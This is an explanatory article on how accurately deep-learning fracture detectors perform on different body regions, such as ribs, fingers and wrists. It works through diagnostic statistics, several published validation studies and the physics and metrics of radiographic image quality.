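# Reliability of deep-learning diagnostic imaging across body regions, and the role of image quality

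## What does it mean for a diagnostic network to work equally well across the body?

Deep-learning diagnostic imaging uses neural networks, programs that learn from labelled examples, to detect disease or injury in medical images such as radiographs (X-ray pictures), mammograms and brain scans. Some of these programs look for one condition in one organ. Others accept radiographs of nearly any bone, so a hospital that installs one will use it on hips, fingers and ribs. Such a program can perform well overall but noticeably worse on some parts of the body. Poor image quality is an obvious possible cause, because some parts are harder to image clearly. Testing this explanation requires some understanding of how a network processes an image and what "accurate" means when comparing regions.

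### From radiograph to verdict

The best-established design is the convolutional neural network, or CNN. *Convolutional neural networks* (Yamashita, Nishio and colleagues, 2018) explains to radiologists how it works. A computer stores a radiograph as a grid of numbers, one brightness value per pixel. The network lays a filter, a small grid of weights that usually measures three by three, over one corner of the image. It multiplies each weight by the pixel value beneath it and adds up the products. The sum becomes one entry in a new grid, the feature map. The network then moves the filter along and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image.

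For example, if each of the filter's three rows reads −1, 0, 1, the products sum to zero over a patch of even brightness. Over a vertical edge where the brightness jumps from 50 to 200, they sum to 3 × (200 − 50) = 450. The feature map therefore has high values along the edges of bones and possibly along a fracture line.

A CNN applies many filters in each layer and sets the negative sums to zero. After some layers, it shrinks the feature maps by pooling, typically by keeping only the largest value in each two-by-two block. This halves the width and height of the maps and makes the network tolerant of small shifts, but loses fine detail. Filters in later layers work on these smaller maps, so they respond to larger and more complicated patterns. A final layer combines the remaining features into one number, and a sigmoid function converts that number to the network's score, which lies between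 0 and 1.

During training, software compares the network's scores with known answers and adjusts each weight *w* to *w* − α × ∂L/∂*w*, where L measures the error and α sets the size of the step. A network trained on several body parts has one set of filters for all of them, tuned to reduce the error over the whole collection. If the collection has ten times as many wrist images as rib images, the wrist images have roughly ten times as much influence on the weights.

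*MURA* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues, 2017) describes a complete system of this kind, which sorted radiographs of the arm, from shoulder to finger, into normal and abnormal. The software first scaled every image to 320 × 320 pixels, the fixed input size of its 169-layer CNN. Radiologists had read the originals on displays of 1,500 × 2,000 pixels, about 29 times as many. The network scored each view of the limb separately, and the software averaged the scores. An average above 0.5 counted as abnormal, and this cut-off, called the operating threshold, was the same for all seven regions of the arm. Many newer systems replace the CNN with a vision transformer, a network that relates patches of the image to one another, but they still scale the images and apply a threshold.

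Three properties of an image affect the filters' input. Sharpness is how abruptly brightness changes at a real edge. In the example above, if blur reduced the jump to one from 100 to 150, the filter's response would fall from 450 to 150. Spatial resolution is the smallest detail an image can show. Radiographers measure it in line pairs per millimetre, according to *Guidelines for Image Evaluation*, a chapter of a university radiography textbook. Geometric distortion misrepresents size or shape because of the distances and angles between the X-ray tube, body and detector.

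### Marking the answers

To measure a network's accuracy, researchers compare its answers with a benchmark. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, call this benchmark the reference standard, a term they prefer to "ground truth" because medical labels may themselves be uncertain. In MURA the reference standard was the majority vote of three radiologists. Other studies use the written radiology report, or a CT scan of the same patient.

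Take an invented clinic that runs a fracture detector on 1,000 radiographs, 200 of which show a fracture according to the reference standard. A confusion table sorts the results:

| | Fracture | No fracture | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the detector | 181 | 80 | 261 |
| Not flagged | 19 | 720 | 739 |
| Total | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the detector flags, here 181 of 200, or 90.5%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it does not flag, here 720 of 800, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of healthy cases that it does flag, here 10%. The overall share of correct answers, 901 of 1,000, is a poor guide because a detector that never flagged anything would get 800 right.

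Cohen's kappa corrects for this by removing the agreement expected from chance alone. The detector flags 26.1% of the radiographs, and the reference standard marks 20% as fractured. If the flags fell at random, the two would agree on a fracture in 0.261 × 0.200 = 5.2% of cases and on no fracture in 0.739 × 0.800 = 59.1%, for a total of 64.3%. The observed agreement is 90.1%. Kappa divides the excess over chance by the largest possible excess, which gives (0.901 − 0.643) / (1 − 0.643) = 0.72.

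All of these figures change with the threshold. Lowering it catches more fractures but also causes more false alarms. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) summarizes performance across all thresholds. The curve plots sensitivity against the false positive rate at each threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen diseased case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. An AUROC of 0.5 is therefore no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

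*On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) includes a short proof that the area under the ROC curve equals the probability that a random diseased case outscores a random healthy one. As the threshold *t* falls past the healthy scores, the area accumulates as ∫ S(*t*) f(*t*) d*t*, where S(*t*) is the sensitivity at *t* and f(*t*) is the density of healthy scores there. S(*t*) is also the probability that a diseased case outscores a healthy case whose score is exactly *t*, so averaging it over all healthy scores gives the probability for a random pair.

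### Body regions inside an average

An anatomical subgroup is the set of images in a collection that show one body part, such as the wrist, or one position within an organ, such as the upper front teeth. The subgroup gap is the difference in a stated measure between two subgroups, or between one subgroup and the whole collection.

Anatomical subgroups differ from the patient groups, such as sex, age or race, that fairness research compares. Reporting rules already touch on patient groups, since *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* (Sounderajah, Guni and Liu, 2025) encourages researchers to discuss algorithmic bias and fairness. One person can supply images to several anatomical subgroups in a single visit, whereas their age and sex are the same in every image. The body part also determines how large the bones are, what lies in front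 of them and the angle from which the radiographer takes the image. But if a hospital's hip radiographs come mostly from old patients, a performance gap that appears to be due to the hip may actually be due to age.

Suppose that 180 of the invented clinic's 200 fractures are in the wrist and 20 are in the ribs, and that the detector finds 171 of the wrist fractures (95%) and 10 of the rib fractures (50%). Its overall sensitivity is 181 of 200, or 90.5%. This figure is the average of the regional sensitivities weighted by each region's share of the fractures, 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 50%, so the ribs have little effect on it. Even a detector that missed every rib fracture would reach 85.5%. With the same regional sensitivities, the detector's overall sensitivity would be 72.5% in a trauma unit that saw as many broken ribs as broken wrists. When the weak cases are unlabelled, researchers call the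 problem hidden stratification. Here the body region is labelled, so a table of sensitivity by region is enough to reveal it.

Ruitenbeek, Sahil and colleagues (2025) found a similar but milder contrast at a Rotterdam hospital. In *Cross-validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture classification and localization*, they tested a detector trained on about 1.6 million Indian radiographs on 14,311 Dutch ones. Overall sensitivity was 87.1%, but it was 76.6% for ribs, which accounted for only 94 of the 4,156 radiographs with fractures. If the tool had missed all 94, its overall sensitivity would have fallen to about 85.4%, a drop that few readers of an abstract would notice.

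The tool also located rib fractures poorly, which its sensitivity did not show. When the researchers checked where the tool placed its marks, its box overlapped the radiologists' box, by the study's lenient criterion, for 367 of 408 clavicle fractures but only 6 of 88 rib fractures. For sensitivity, a flag on a radiograph with a broken rib counts as a success even when the mark is on the wrong rib.

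*Diagnostic value of artificial intelligence-based software*, a test on children's arms, shows that one measure per region is not enough either. Sensitivity was 89% overall, 96% at the wrist and 73% for fingers, so the software missed more in the fingers. At the elbow, sensitivity was 87%, close to the overall figure, but specificity was only 65%, against 91% overall, so about one in three healthy elbows set off a false alarm.

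The reference standard can also be less accurate for some body regions than others. The Rotterdam team relied on routine radiology reports and did not check them against CT or MRI. If radiologists miss a faint rib fracture and the network finds it, the study counts the finding as a false alarm. *TRIAGE*, a framework for evaluating clinical AI, warns that label errors can hide or distort differences between subgroups when the errors cluster in one of them. It discusses demographic groups, but the same reasoning applies to body regions.

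### Same ranking, different errors

A network can rank images equally well in two regions and still miss far more disease in one of them. Suppose the raw scores (before the sigmoid) for healthy and fractured images are each normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. On wrists, the mean score is 0 for healthy images and 2 for fractured ones. On ribs, both means are one unit lower, at −1 and 1. The AUROC is 0.92 in both regions because the distance between the means is the same. At a shared threshold of 1, however, the network detects 84% of wrist fractures but only 50% of rib fractures, with false-positive rates of 16% on wrists and 2% on ribs. Lowering the threshold to 0 for ribs alone would make both rates match those on wrists, without retraining.

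Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern between patient groups. In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models arise at the shared decision threshold*, they tested 117 chest radiograph models, each with one threshold for all patients, in two hospitals that recorded patients' race. No model's AUROC differed significantly between race groups within either hospital. The false positive rate differed significantly in 107 models in the first hospital, by a median of 12 false alarms per 100 healthy radiographs, and in 54 models in the second, by a median of 6. Sensitivity did not differ significantly in either hospital. The AUROC tests may have missed smaller differences, since a typical test in the first hospital could detect only gaps larger than about 0.08.

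Differences between body regions need not follow the pattern seen between race groups, and in Rotterdam the ribs did not. A pure shift in scores raises sensitivity and lowers specificity, or the reverse. Ruitenbeek and colleagues found that both were lower on ribs (76.6% sensitivity and 70.8% specificity) than on the femur (93.5% and 93.4%). The AUROC was also lower, at 0.83 against 0.96, so the tool separates broken from intact ribs less well than broken from intact femurs. A different threshold could trade missed fractures for false alarms, but it could not close that gap.

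Kappa also changes with the share of abnormal cases, which complicates its interpretation. Kowalska, Holz and colleagues (2026) show this in *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology*, using two examiners who graded the left eyes of 60 dogs. The examiners agreed on 53 eyes, or 88%, but kappa was only 0.18 because nearly all the eyes fell into one category. When the researchers rebalanced the data so that the two categories were about equally common, but kept the agreement at 53 of 60, kappa rose to 0.77.

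The share of abnormal cases varies widely between body parts. In Rotterdam, 69% of clavicle radiographs showed a fracture, compared with 16% of rib radiographs. The tool's sensitivity and specificity on clavicles give a kappa of 0.73. With the same sensitivity and specificity but the ribs' share of fractures, kappa would be 0.60. Rajpurkar and colleagues compared body regions by kappa, so part of any difference between their regions could come from the mix of cases. AUROC does not depend on that mix, which is why *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a set of recommendations on choosing measures for image analysis, rates it well suited to comparisons across datasets.

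Chance also produces gaps, whichever measure is used. If a network finds 10 of 20 fractures, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 70%. A study that compares several groups will also find a gap between the best and the worst even if the network is equally good on all of them. In the first of the two hospitals that Lotfinia and colleagues studied, the median gap in AUROC between the best and worst race group was 0.060, and chance alone would have produced about 0.046. The Rotterdam results cover 15 body parts, so chance alone would have produced some gap there too. But chance is a poor explanation for the ribs' lower AUROC, because its 95% confidence interval runs from 0.78 to 0.88, while the femur's runs from 0.95 to 0.98.

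## How much does accuracy differ from one body region to another?

The Rotterdam detector did worse on ribs than on femurs by more than chance would explain, but that result comes from one program in one hospital. Tests of other networks also show gaps between body regions, but the size of the gaps and the regions with the lowest accuracy vary from test to test.

### Seven regions of the arm

MURA, the collection of arm radiographs that Rajpurkar and colleagues released in 2017, is still a common benchmark. It contains 40,561 images from 14,863 studies, where a study is one examination of one limb, often from several angles. Radiologists at Stanford Hospital labelled each study normal or abnormal during their ordinary work between 2001 and 2012. "Abnormal" covers more than fractures. The researchers read the reports of 100 abnormal studies and found fractures in 53, metal plates or other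 hardware in 48, degenerative joint disease in 35 and other findings in 29. Many of these studies had more than one type of finding.

The network was a DenseNet, a type of CNN in which each layer receives the output of all the layers before it. The researchers started with a version already trained on ImageNet, a collection of everyday photographs, and trained it further on 13,457 MURA studies. They weighted the errors so that normal and abnormal images counted equally within each region. They did not weight the regions against one another, so wrists, with 3,460 training studies, influenced the network much more than humeri, with 592.

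For the test, six radiologists relabelled 207 further studies. The majority vote of three of these radiologists, chosen at random, was the reference standard. The table shows how well the network and each of the other three radiologists agreed with it, measured by Cohen's kappa.

| Region | Training studies | Network | Radiologist 1 | Radiologist 2 | Radiologist 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrist | 3,460 | 0.931 | 0.791 | 0.931 | 0.931 |
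| Hand | 2,018 | 0.851 | 0.661 | 0.927 | 0.789 |
| Forearm | 877 | 0.737 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.798 |
| Shoulder | 2,821 | 0.729 | 0.864 | 0.791 | 0.864 |
| Elbow | 1,754 | 0.710 | 0.850 | 0.710 | 0.719 |
| Humerus | 592 | 0.600 | 0.867 | 0.733 | 0.933 |
| Finger | 1,935 | 0.389 | 0.304 | 0.403 | 0.410 |
| All regions | 13,457 | 0.705 | 0.731 | 0.763 | 0.778 |

The network and all three radiologists did worst on fingers, where the network came close to the best radiologist. A shortage of training images doesn't explain this, because the network was trained on more than twice as many finger studies as forearm studies. Perhaps finger abnormalities are hard to see. But the majority vote may also have been unreliable for fingers, and disagreeing with a wrong vote lowers a reader's kappa as much as missing a fracture does.

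Rajpurkar and colleagues do not break down the 207 test studies by region, but an even split would give about 30 each. On 30 wrist studies, a kappa of 0.931 would mean one disagreement with the reference standard, which probably explains why the network and two of the radiologists have the same score. The network's kappa of 0.389 on fingers would mean about nine disagreements.

### The margin of error on a few dozen cases

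A measured sensitivity depends partly on which cases happen to be in the test. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true values that are reasonably compatible with the measured one. For a proportion *p* measured on *n* cases, the Wilson method, which suits small samples, gives the interval

(*p* + z²/2*n* ± z√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + z²/4*n*²)) / (1 + z²/*n*), with z = 1.96.

Suppose a detector finds 75% of the fractures in a test. If the test contained 20 fractures, the 95% Wilson confidence interval is 53% to 89%. If it contained 200, the interval is 69% to 80%, about a third as wide.

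A comparison between two regions combines the uncertainty in both estimates. If a detector finds 75% of fractures in one region and 90% in another, with *n* fractures in each, the standard error of the difference is √(0.75 × 0.25/*n* + 0.90 × 0.10/*n*). With 20 fractures per region, the 15-point gap has a margin of error of 23 points, so the true gap could easily be zero. With 200 per region, the margin is 7 points, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. The margin falls below 15 points at about 48 fractures per region.

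The intervals that Rajpurkar and colleagues printed beside their kappas are much narrower than the standard formula gives. For all 207 studies together, they report a kappa of 0.705 with an interval of 0.700 to 0.710. The usual standard error of kappa is √(pₒ(1 − pₒ)/*n*) / (1 − pₑ), where pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ the agreement expected by chance. Here pₒ is about 0.85 and pₑ about 0.5, which gives a standard error of 0.05 and an interval of roughly 0.61 to 0.80. Using the square of the standard error instead reproduces the printed interval, so someone probably left out a square root. The regional intervals fit the same mistake, and correcting it widens the interval for fingers from 0.33–0.45 to 0.05–0.72 and the one for wrists from 0.92–0.94 to about 0.80–1.

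With the wider intervals, the gap of 0.54 between wrists and fingers is about three standard errors, so it is probably real. The gap of 0.33 between wrists and humeri is only about two standard errors. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because seven regions form 21 pairs and chance alone produces a gap that large in about one pair in 20. Chance could also easily explain the order of the regions that score between wrists and fingers, and the network's overall shortfall against the radiologists.

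### Larger tests and other regions

Larger test sets give more precise estimates of accuracy. In *Assessment of a deep-learning system for fracture detection in musculoskeletal radiographs*, Jones, Sharma and colleagues (2020) covered 16 body regions. They trained ten CNNs on radiographs from a collection of 715,343 and averaged the networks' scores. The input images were 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, about ten times as many pixels as the MURA network used. The test set had 16,019 radiographs, about 1,000 for each region, because they over-sampled rarely imaged parts such as the clavicle. About 15% of the radiographs showed a fracture.

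The AUROC was 0.974 overall and above 0.98 in more than half of the regions. It was highest for the knee, at 0.996 (95% interval 0.993 to 0.998), and lowest for the foot, at 0.888 (0.851 to 0.922). These intervals are far apart, so chance is unlikely to explain the difference. The model gave a random healthy foot a higher score than a random broken one about 11% of the time, compared with 0.4% for knees.

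Jones and colleagues also set a separate threshold for each region, aiming for 92.5% sensitivity everywhere, but this does not affect the AUROC. Some of the variation may come from the reference standard, the majority vote of three surgeons or radiologists. The overall AUROC rose to 0.993 when the researchers left out the 1,265 radiographs on which the three disagreed, so regions with more of these radiographs would tend to score lower.

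Giving each region its own weights did not remove the gaps in a newer network trained on MURA. Shah, Wajid and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Two-Stage Xception-Swin Transformer Learning*, combined a CNN with a vision transformer. Their system first identifies the body part, correctly for 96% of images, and then applies a version of the network tuned to that part. The AUROC still ranged from 0.77 for hands to 0.91 for elbows. The accuracies and Wilson intervals below come from the paper, and the last two columns are calculated from its counts of right and wrong answers, which it gives for every region except the finger.

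| Region | Accuracy (95% interval) | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elbow | 85.4% (81.2–88.9) | 79% | 92% |
| Wrist | 85.3% (82.6–87.7) | 75% | 93% |
| Humerus | 84.7% (80.0–88.7) | 85% | 84% |
| Forearm | 81.1% (76.5–84.9) | 66% | 96% |
| Shoulder | 80.8% (76.3–84.7) | 76% | 85% |
| Hand | 75.0% (71.4–78.3) | 47% | 95% |
| Finger | 72.9% (68.1–77.2) | – | – |

The network missed 101 of the 189 abnormal hand images, more than half. Shah and colleagues report a "recall" of 0.75 for hands, but they average it over normal and abnormal images, so it equals the accuracy, not the sensitivity that "recall" usually means.

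The intervals in the table are somewhat too narrow because the 3,197 test images come from 1,199 studies, and a network that misreads one view of a limb is more likely to misread the others. If each study counted as a single case, the intervals would be about 1.6 times as wide, but accuracy would still be lower for hands and fingers than for wrists.

Fingers also ranked near the bottom in 2017, but the hand was then the network's second-best region, with a kappa of 0.851. In the test by Shah and colleagues, it was the worst, at 0.445. They warn against comparing the two sets of kappas directly because they used MURA's public validation set, as the original test set is private, and scored single images, whereas the 2017 team scored whole studies. Even so, a region's rank in one test is a poor guide to its rank in another.

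Commercial detectors have been tested on a wider range of bones, including those of the trunk. BoneView, made by the French company Gleamer, draws a box around suspected fractures on radiographs. In a study funded by Gleamer, 24 American clinicians read the radiographs of 480 patients with and without BoneView's help. Half of the patients had fractures, and each of eight body regions had about 60 patients. On its own, BoneView reached an AUROC of 0.98 for the elbow and arm, 0.97 for the foot and ankle, 0.86 for the spine and 0.75 for the ribs. The confidence interval for the ribs is wide (0.60 to 0.87), but it lies well below the interval for the elbow and arm (0.96 to 0.99). The foot was among BoneView's strongest regions, although it was the weakest in the study by Jones and colleagues.

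BoneView found every fracture in 77% of the patients with broken ribs and raised a false alarm in 31% of the rib patients without a fracture. Without BoneView, the clinicians found every fracture in 29% of their readings of patients with broken ribs, compared with 65% across all regions. BoneView's marks raised the rib figure to 45%.

The clinicians' sensitivity rose significantly in six regions, but not in the spine or in the shoulder and clavicle. However, a direct test found no significant difference in the gain between regions (*p* = 0.30). Differences this large would often arise by chance even if the software helped equally in every region. With so few patients in each region, a real gain can easily reach significance in one region and miss it in another.

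Pooling several studies reduces this problem. *Artificial intelligence in commercial fracture detection products* (Husarek, Hess and colleagues, 2024) combined 17 studies of commercial detectors, with 38,978 radiographs and 8,150 fractures. Used alone, the detectors had a pooled sensitivity of 91% and a specificity of 89%. Sensitivity was highest for the hand and wrist, at 95% (92% to 96%), and lowest for ribs, at 66% (44% to 84%). On the spine, the detectors found most fractures but raised many false alarms, with a specificity of 63% (53% to 73%). BoneView's spine results were more balanced in the eight-region study, with 77% sensitivity and 80% specificity.

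Husarek and colleagues did not compare the regions statistically, and the figures for different regions came from different studies. Differences between the pooled figures may therefore partly reflect different patients, products or reference standards. For example, BoneView's sensitivity was 72% (65% to 79%) in one pooled study of hands and wrists that used CT scans as the reference standard. Most of the other pooled studies relied on experts reading the same kind of radiographs as the software. Those studies do not count fractures that no expert can see on a radiograph, so missing them does not lower the software's measured sensitivity.

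Ribs are the most consistent weakness in these results, as they were in the earlier Rotterdam test. The evidence for most other regions is thinner than the number of patients suggests. *AI fracture detection tools tested head-to-head*, an article on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, describes a 2025 prospective trial of BoneView and two competitors, Rayvolve and RBfracture, in 1,037 adults. The trial covered 22 body regions, but only about 307 patients (29.6%) had a fracture, an average of 14 per region.

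### One region in three hospitals

A recent validation of RBfracture, software made by the Danish company Radiobotics, gives reason to doubt that accuracy on a body region is a fixed property of the software, though most of these comparisons treat it that way. *Radiology* published the study on August 18, 2026, and AuntMinnie's *AI fracture detection device validated across three European hospitals* (2026) summarizes its results. Van Der Zwart, Ruitenbeek and colleagues (2025) presented the design and first findings in a congress poster.

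University hospitals in Copenhagen, Berlin and Rotterdam each supplied 500 consecutive patients aged 21 or older with a suspected fracture of a limb or the pelvis. Consecutive enrollment matters because a hand-picked set can contain too many obvious fractures. Radiobotics had developed the software on more than 320,000 radiographs from over 100 radiology departments and fixed the threshold before the study. The researchers did not adjust the threshold for any hospital.

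A musculoskeletal radiologist marked the fractures in all 1,500 patients. A second reader at each hospital independently marked that hospital's cases, and another radiologist settled disagreements. Follow-up CT or MRI reports were available for 123 patients but changed the reference standard for only three. The reference standard therefore depends almost entirely on what experts could see on radiographs.

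Overall sensitivity ranged from 80% to 86% and overall specificity from 93% to 96% across the three hospitals, with no significant differences between them. For wrists, hands and fingers, however, sensitivity was 75% at one hospital and 91% and 94% at the other two (*p* = 0.004).

At two of the hospitals, RBfracture's sensitivity on wrists and hands was higher than any hospital's overall sensitivity, but at the third it was lower than all the overall figures. The low sensitivity was therefore specific to wrists and hands at that hospital. If the region were difficult in general, sensitivity on it would have been low at all three hospitals, and if the third hospital's results were weak in general, its overall sensitivity would also have been lower. The program and its threshold were the same at every hospital, so unless the gap is due to chance, the cause must be local, such as the images,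 the patients or how the readers set the reference standard.

The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it could be. Van Der Zwart and colleagues divided the patients into six anatomical groups and analysed only those with at least 20 fractures. The leg and knee group had 14, 16 and 16 fractures at the three hospitals. The shoulder group had 13 in both Berlin and Rotterdam, and the hip group had 17 in Berlin and 4 in Rotterdam. The researchers dropped all three groups from the final comparison, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Dutch-led study shows AI's accuracy for fracture detection*. Comparing sensitivity between each pair of hospitals in the remaining three groups would take nine tests. If there were no real differences, at least one of nine independent tests would give a *p*-value of 0.004 or lower about 3.5% of the time. If the researchers also compared specificity, the figure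 would be about 7%.

A confidence interval for the 75% cannot be calculated from the published summary. AuntMinnie gives counts beside the percentages, such as 400 of 500 for a sensitivity of 80% and 465 of 500 for a specificity of 93%. These counts cannot be right, because sensitivity covers only patients with a fracture and specificity only those without, and each hospital had 500 patients in total. Each group had at least 20 fractures, but with only 20 at each hospital, a gap between 75% and 91% would be well within the margin of error.

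The hospitals also differed more than their overall sensitivities suggest. Van Der Zwart and colleagues found an AUROC of 0.95 in Rotterdam, significantly higher than the 0.90 in Copenhagen and the 0.91 in Berlin. They planned to exclude radiographs that were unfit for clinical use because of bad positioning, exposure or movement, but found none. Grossly defective images therefore cannot explain the weak result on wrists and hands, although subtler differences in quality might.

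In a second part of the study, 12 clinicians, four from each hospital, read their own hospital's 500 cases with and without RBfracture. The software raised their sensitivity by 11 percentage points and barely changed their specificity. This gain is an average over three hospitals and all body regions, so it could hide the same kind of local weakness. In their poster, the researchers recommended local validation and possibly adjustments for particular body regions. The 75% result supports local validation more directly, because adjusting the software for wrists and hands everywhere would also have changed its behaviour at the two hospitals where it was doing well.

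### Different injuries within a region

Accuracy also varies within a region. *External validation of an AI-Based fracture detection tool* (2026) tested a tool on hip and pelvis radiographs at several hospitals. The tool's accuracy was high overall, but its sensitivity was only moderate for fractures of the pelvis and of the acetabulum, the socket of the hip joint. The most frequently missed fractures included breaks on one side of the front arch of the pelvis and breaks in the neck of the femur just below its head. Old fractures lowered specificity.

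Feet show a similar contrast. Paul Botti and colleagues at Geneva University Hospitals compared BoneView with specialist radiologists on six months of emergency radiographs of adult feet and ankles. Morton (2026), in *ECR*, reports that the software matched the radiologists on most fractures but did worse on the most clinically challenging injuries, and that the team advised paying particular attention to the midfoot. Two hospitals using the same software on equally good images could therefore measure different sensitivities for the foot if one sees more midfoot injuries.

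## Why does image quality differ between body regions, and how is it measured?

The same X-ray machine produces clearer images of some parts of the body than others. A finger is thin, lies flat on the detector and is easy to hold still. Ribs are harder to image clearly because the chest is thick and moves with each breath, and other structures lie in front of and behind them. To test whether such differences explain the gaps in accuracy, researchers have to measure image quality, but most of their measures also change with the anatomy.

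### Thickness and scatter

A radiograph records how much radiation gets through the body, so thicker parts need a higher dose to produce the same image. At tube voltages of 80 to 100 kilovolts (kV), which suit the trunk, the dose at the skin must roughly double for every extra 50 mm of tissue, according to *Optimisation in general radiography* (Martin, 2007), a guide written when most hospitals still used film. A body part 200 mm thick therefore needs about eight times the dose of one 50 mm thick.

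Without the extra dose, the image becomes noisier. X-rays arrive as separate photons, and if a pixel receives *N* of them on average, the number varies by about √*N*. The relative noise is 1/√*N*, which is 1% for 10,000 photons and 2.8% for an eighth as many. Radiographers therefore give thick parts more radiation. Martin's suggested reference dose is 0.2 milligray for a frontal chest radiograph and 14 milligray for a side view of the lower spine. To limit the risk to the patient, radiographers also raise the tube voltage, from 50–60 kV for arms, hands and feet to 80–85 kV for the abdomen and pelvis. Higher-energy photons penetrate better, but bone and soft tissue absorb them more equally, which lowers the contrast between the two.

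Scatter lowers contrast further. Some photons change direction inside the body and reach the detector in the wrong place, adding a haze. If there are *s* scattered photons for every useful one, contrast is multiplied by 1/(1 + *s*), which leaves two-thirds of it at *s* = 0.5 and a quarter at *s* = 3. In the simulations reported in *Investigation of the origin of scatter components transmitted through anti-scatter grids*, *s* rose with thickness.

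A grid of thin lead strips in front of the detector blocks much of the scatter, but it also absorbs some useful photons, so the patient needs a higher dose. *New automated fluoroscopic systems for pediatric applications* compared X-ray images of test objects taken with and without a grid. Removing the grid made little difference to visible detail through 5 cm of acrylic but significantly reduced it through thicker blocks. *Antiscatter grid use in pediatric digital tomosynthesis imaging* recommends a grid unless the patient is roughly 10 cm thick or less. Radiographers can therefore image a hand without a grid, but an adult's abdomen needs one.

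### Distance, movement and overlap

X-rays spread out from the tube, so a bone's shadow is larger than the bone. The magnification is

M = (source to detector distance) / (source to object distance).

The rays also start from a small area, the focal spot, instead of a single point. Each side of the spot casts the edge of a bone onto a slightly different place on the detector, so the edge becomes a narrow band. By similar triangles, the width of the band is

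U = focal spot × (M − 1).

Suppose the detector is 1 m from a focal spot 1 mm wide. For a structure 10 mm above the detector, such as a finger bone, M is 1,000/990 = 1.01 and the blur is about 0.01 mm. For a structure 150 mm above it, deep in the trunk, M is 1,000/850 = 1.18 and the blur is about 0.18 mm. The second structure also appears about 16% too large relative to the first, which is a form of geometric distortion. Moving the tube back to 3 m would reduce the second structure's blur to 0.05 mm, but the beam would be one-ninth as intense at the detector.

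Even the larger blur is only about one pixel wide on a modern detector. When a radiograph 300 mm wide is shrunk to the MURA network's 320-pixel input, each pixel covers 0.94 mm, about five times the width of that blur. Focal-spot blur is therefore unlikely to explain much of the network's error in any region.

Movement can degrade an image more. A structure that moves at 10 mm per second during a 0.05-second exposure blurs across 0.5 mm. Breathing moves the ribs, while a radiographer can usually support a hand or foot to keep it still. Portable units, which staff bring to patients who cannot travel to the X-ray room, also reduce image quality. Martin notes that they produce less radiation, so exposures may take longer, and that staff cannot align the tube and detector as accurately.

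A radiograph also flattens the body into two dimensions, so each pixel combines everything along the path of the beam. Martin counts variation in the tissue around a structure as noise, alongside the random variation in photons. More radiation reduces the random noise, but the heart still lies over the ribs, so a sharp, well-exposed image can still show a fracture poorly.

Partly for this reason, the European guidelines that Martin cites define good quality separately for each examination. A chest radiograph should show the small vessels at the edge of the lung and the spine through the shadow of the heart. A pelvic radiograph should show the necks of the femurs and the joints at the base of the spine.

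Engineers can test imaging equipment without a patient. The modulation transfer function gives the share of an object's contrast that the system preserves at each level of detail, and the detective quantum efficiency measures how well the system uses the radiation it receives. Neither measure shows whether a particular patient moved, so researchers also use image-quality metrics, which software computes from the image itself.

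### Measuring edges and noise

The variance of the Laplacian is a common measure of sharpness. For each pixel, the software adds the values of the four neighbours (above, below, left and right) and subtracts four times the pixel's own value. The result is zero where brightness is even or changes steadily, and large where it changes abruptly. The score is the variance of these results over the whole image.

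At a vertical edge where brightness jumps from 50 to 200, the Laplacian is 3 × 50 + 200 − 4 × 50 = 150 at the last dark pixel in each row and −150 at the first bright one. If blur spreads the jump over three steps (50, 100, 150, 200), the largest values are 50 and −50. The variance depends on the squares of these values, so it falls to a ninth.

The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) is the average brightness of a structure divided by the standard deviation of brightness in an area that should be uniform. The contrast-to-noise ratio (CNR) replaces the average brightness of one structure with the difference in average brightness between two tissues. If bone averages 200, soft tissue averages 150 and the noise has a standard deviation of 10, the CNR is 5. The toolkit *AnatomIQ* (2026) rates a CNR of at least 5 as adequate and one below 3 as inadequate.

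### Comparing an image with a clean copy

Other metrics measure how far an image has departed from a perfect version of itself. The peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) starts from the mean squared error (MSE), the average squared difference between matching pixels, and converts it to decibels:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(L² / MSE),

where L is the range of possible brightness values, usually 255. A higher PSNR means a closer match.

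The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows of the two images, *x* and *y*, and averages the results:

SSIM = [(2μₓμᵧ + C₁)(2σₓᵧ + C₂)] / [(μₓ² + μᵧ² + C₁)(σₓ² + σᵧ² + C₂)].

Here μ is the average brightness in a window, σ² its variance and σₓᵧ the covariance between the two windows. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. The first factor compares brightness, and the second compares contrast and pattern. Identical images score 1.

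Both metrics treat all pixels alike, which is a serious weakness when the evidence of disease is small. If software erased a fracture line 2 pixels wide and 30 long from a radiograph of 1,024 × 1,024 pixels, changing each of the line's 60 pixels by 50 units, the PSNR would be 56.6 decibels. Brightening the whole original image by one unit, which nobody would notice, would give a worse score of 48.1 decibels, even though the fracture would still be visible.

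PSNR and SSIM compare an image with a clean copy, which hospitals don't have for an ordinary radiograph. These measures are therefore mainly useful in experiments, where researchers degrade a good image and keep the original.

### Metrics built on photographs

BRISQUE (Blind/Referenceless Image Spatial Quality Evaluator) and NIQE (Natural Image Quality Evaluator) need no copy. Both begin by normalizing brightness locally. For each pixel with brightness I, the software calculates the weighted average μ and standard deviation σ of the surrounding pixels, and then

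Î = (I − μ) / (σ + C),

where C is usually 1. A pixel of 120 in an area with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 19 becomes 20/20 = 1. So does a pixel of 60 in a darker, flatter area with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 9. The step removes most differences in lighting and contrast and leaves the fine texture.

In undamaged photographs, the normalized values follow a bell-shaped distribution, which blur and noise change in characteristic ways. The software fits curves to the values and to the products of neighbouring values in four directions, then repeats this at half the resolution, which gives 36 numbers in all.

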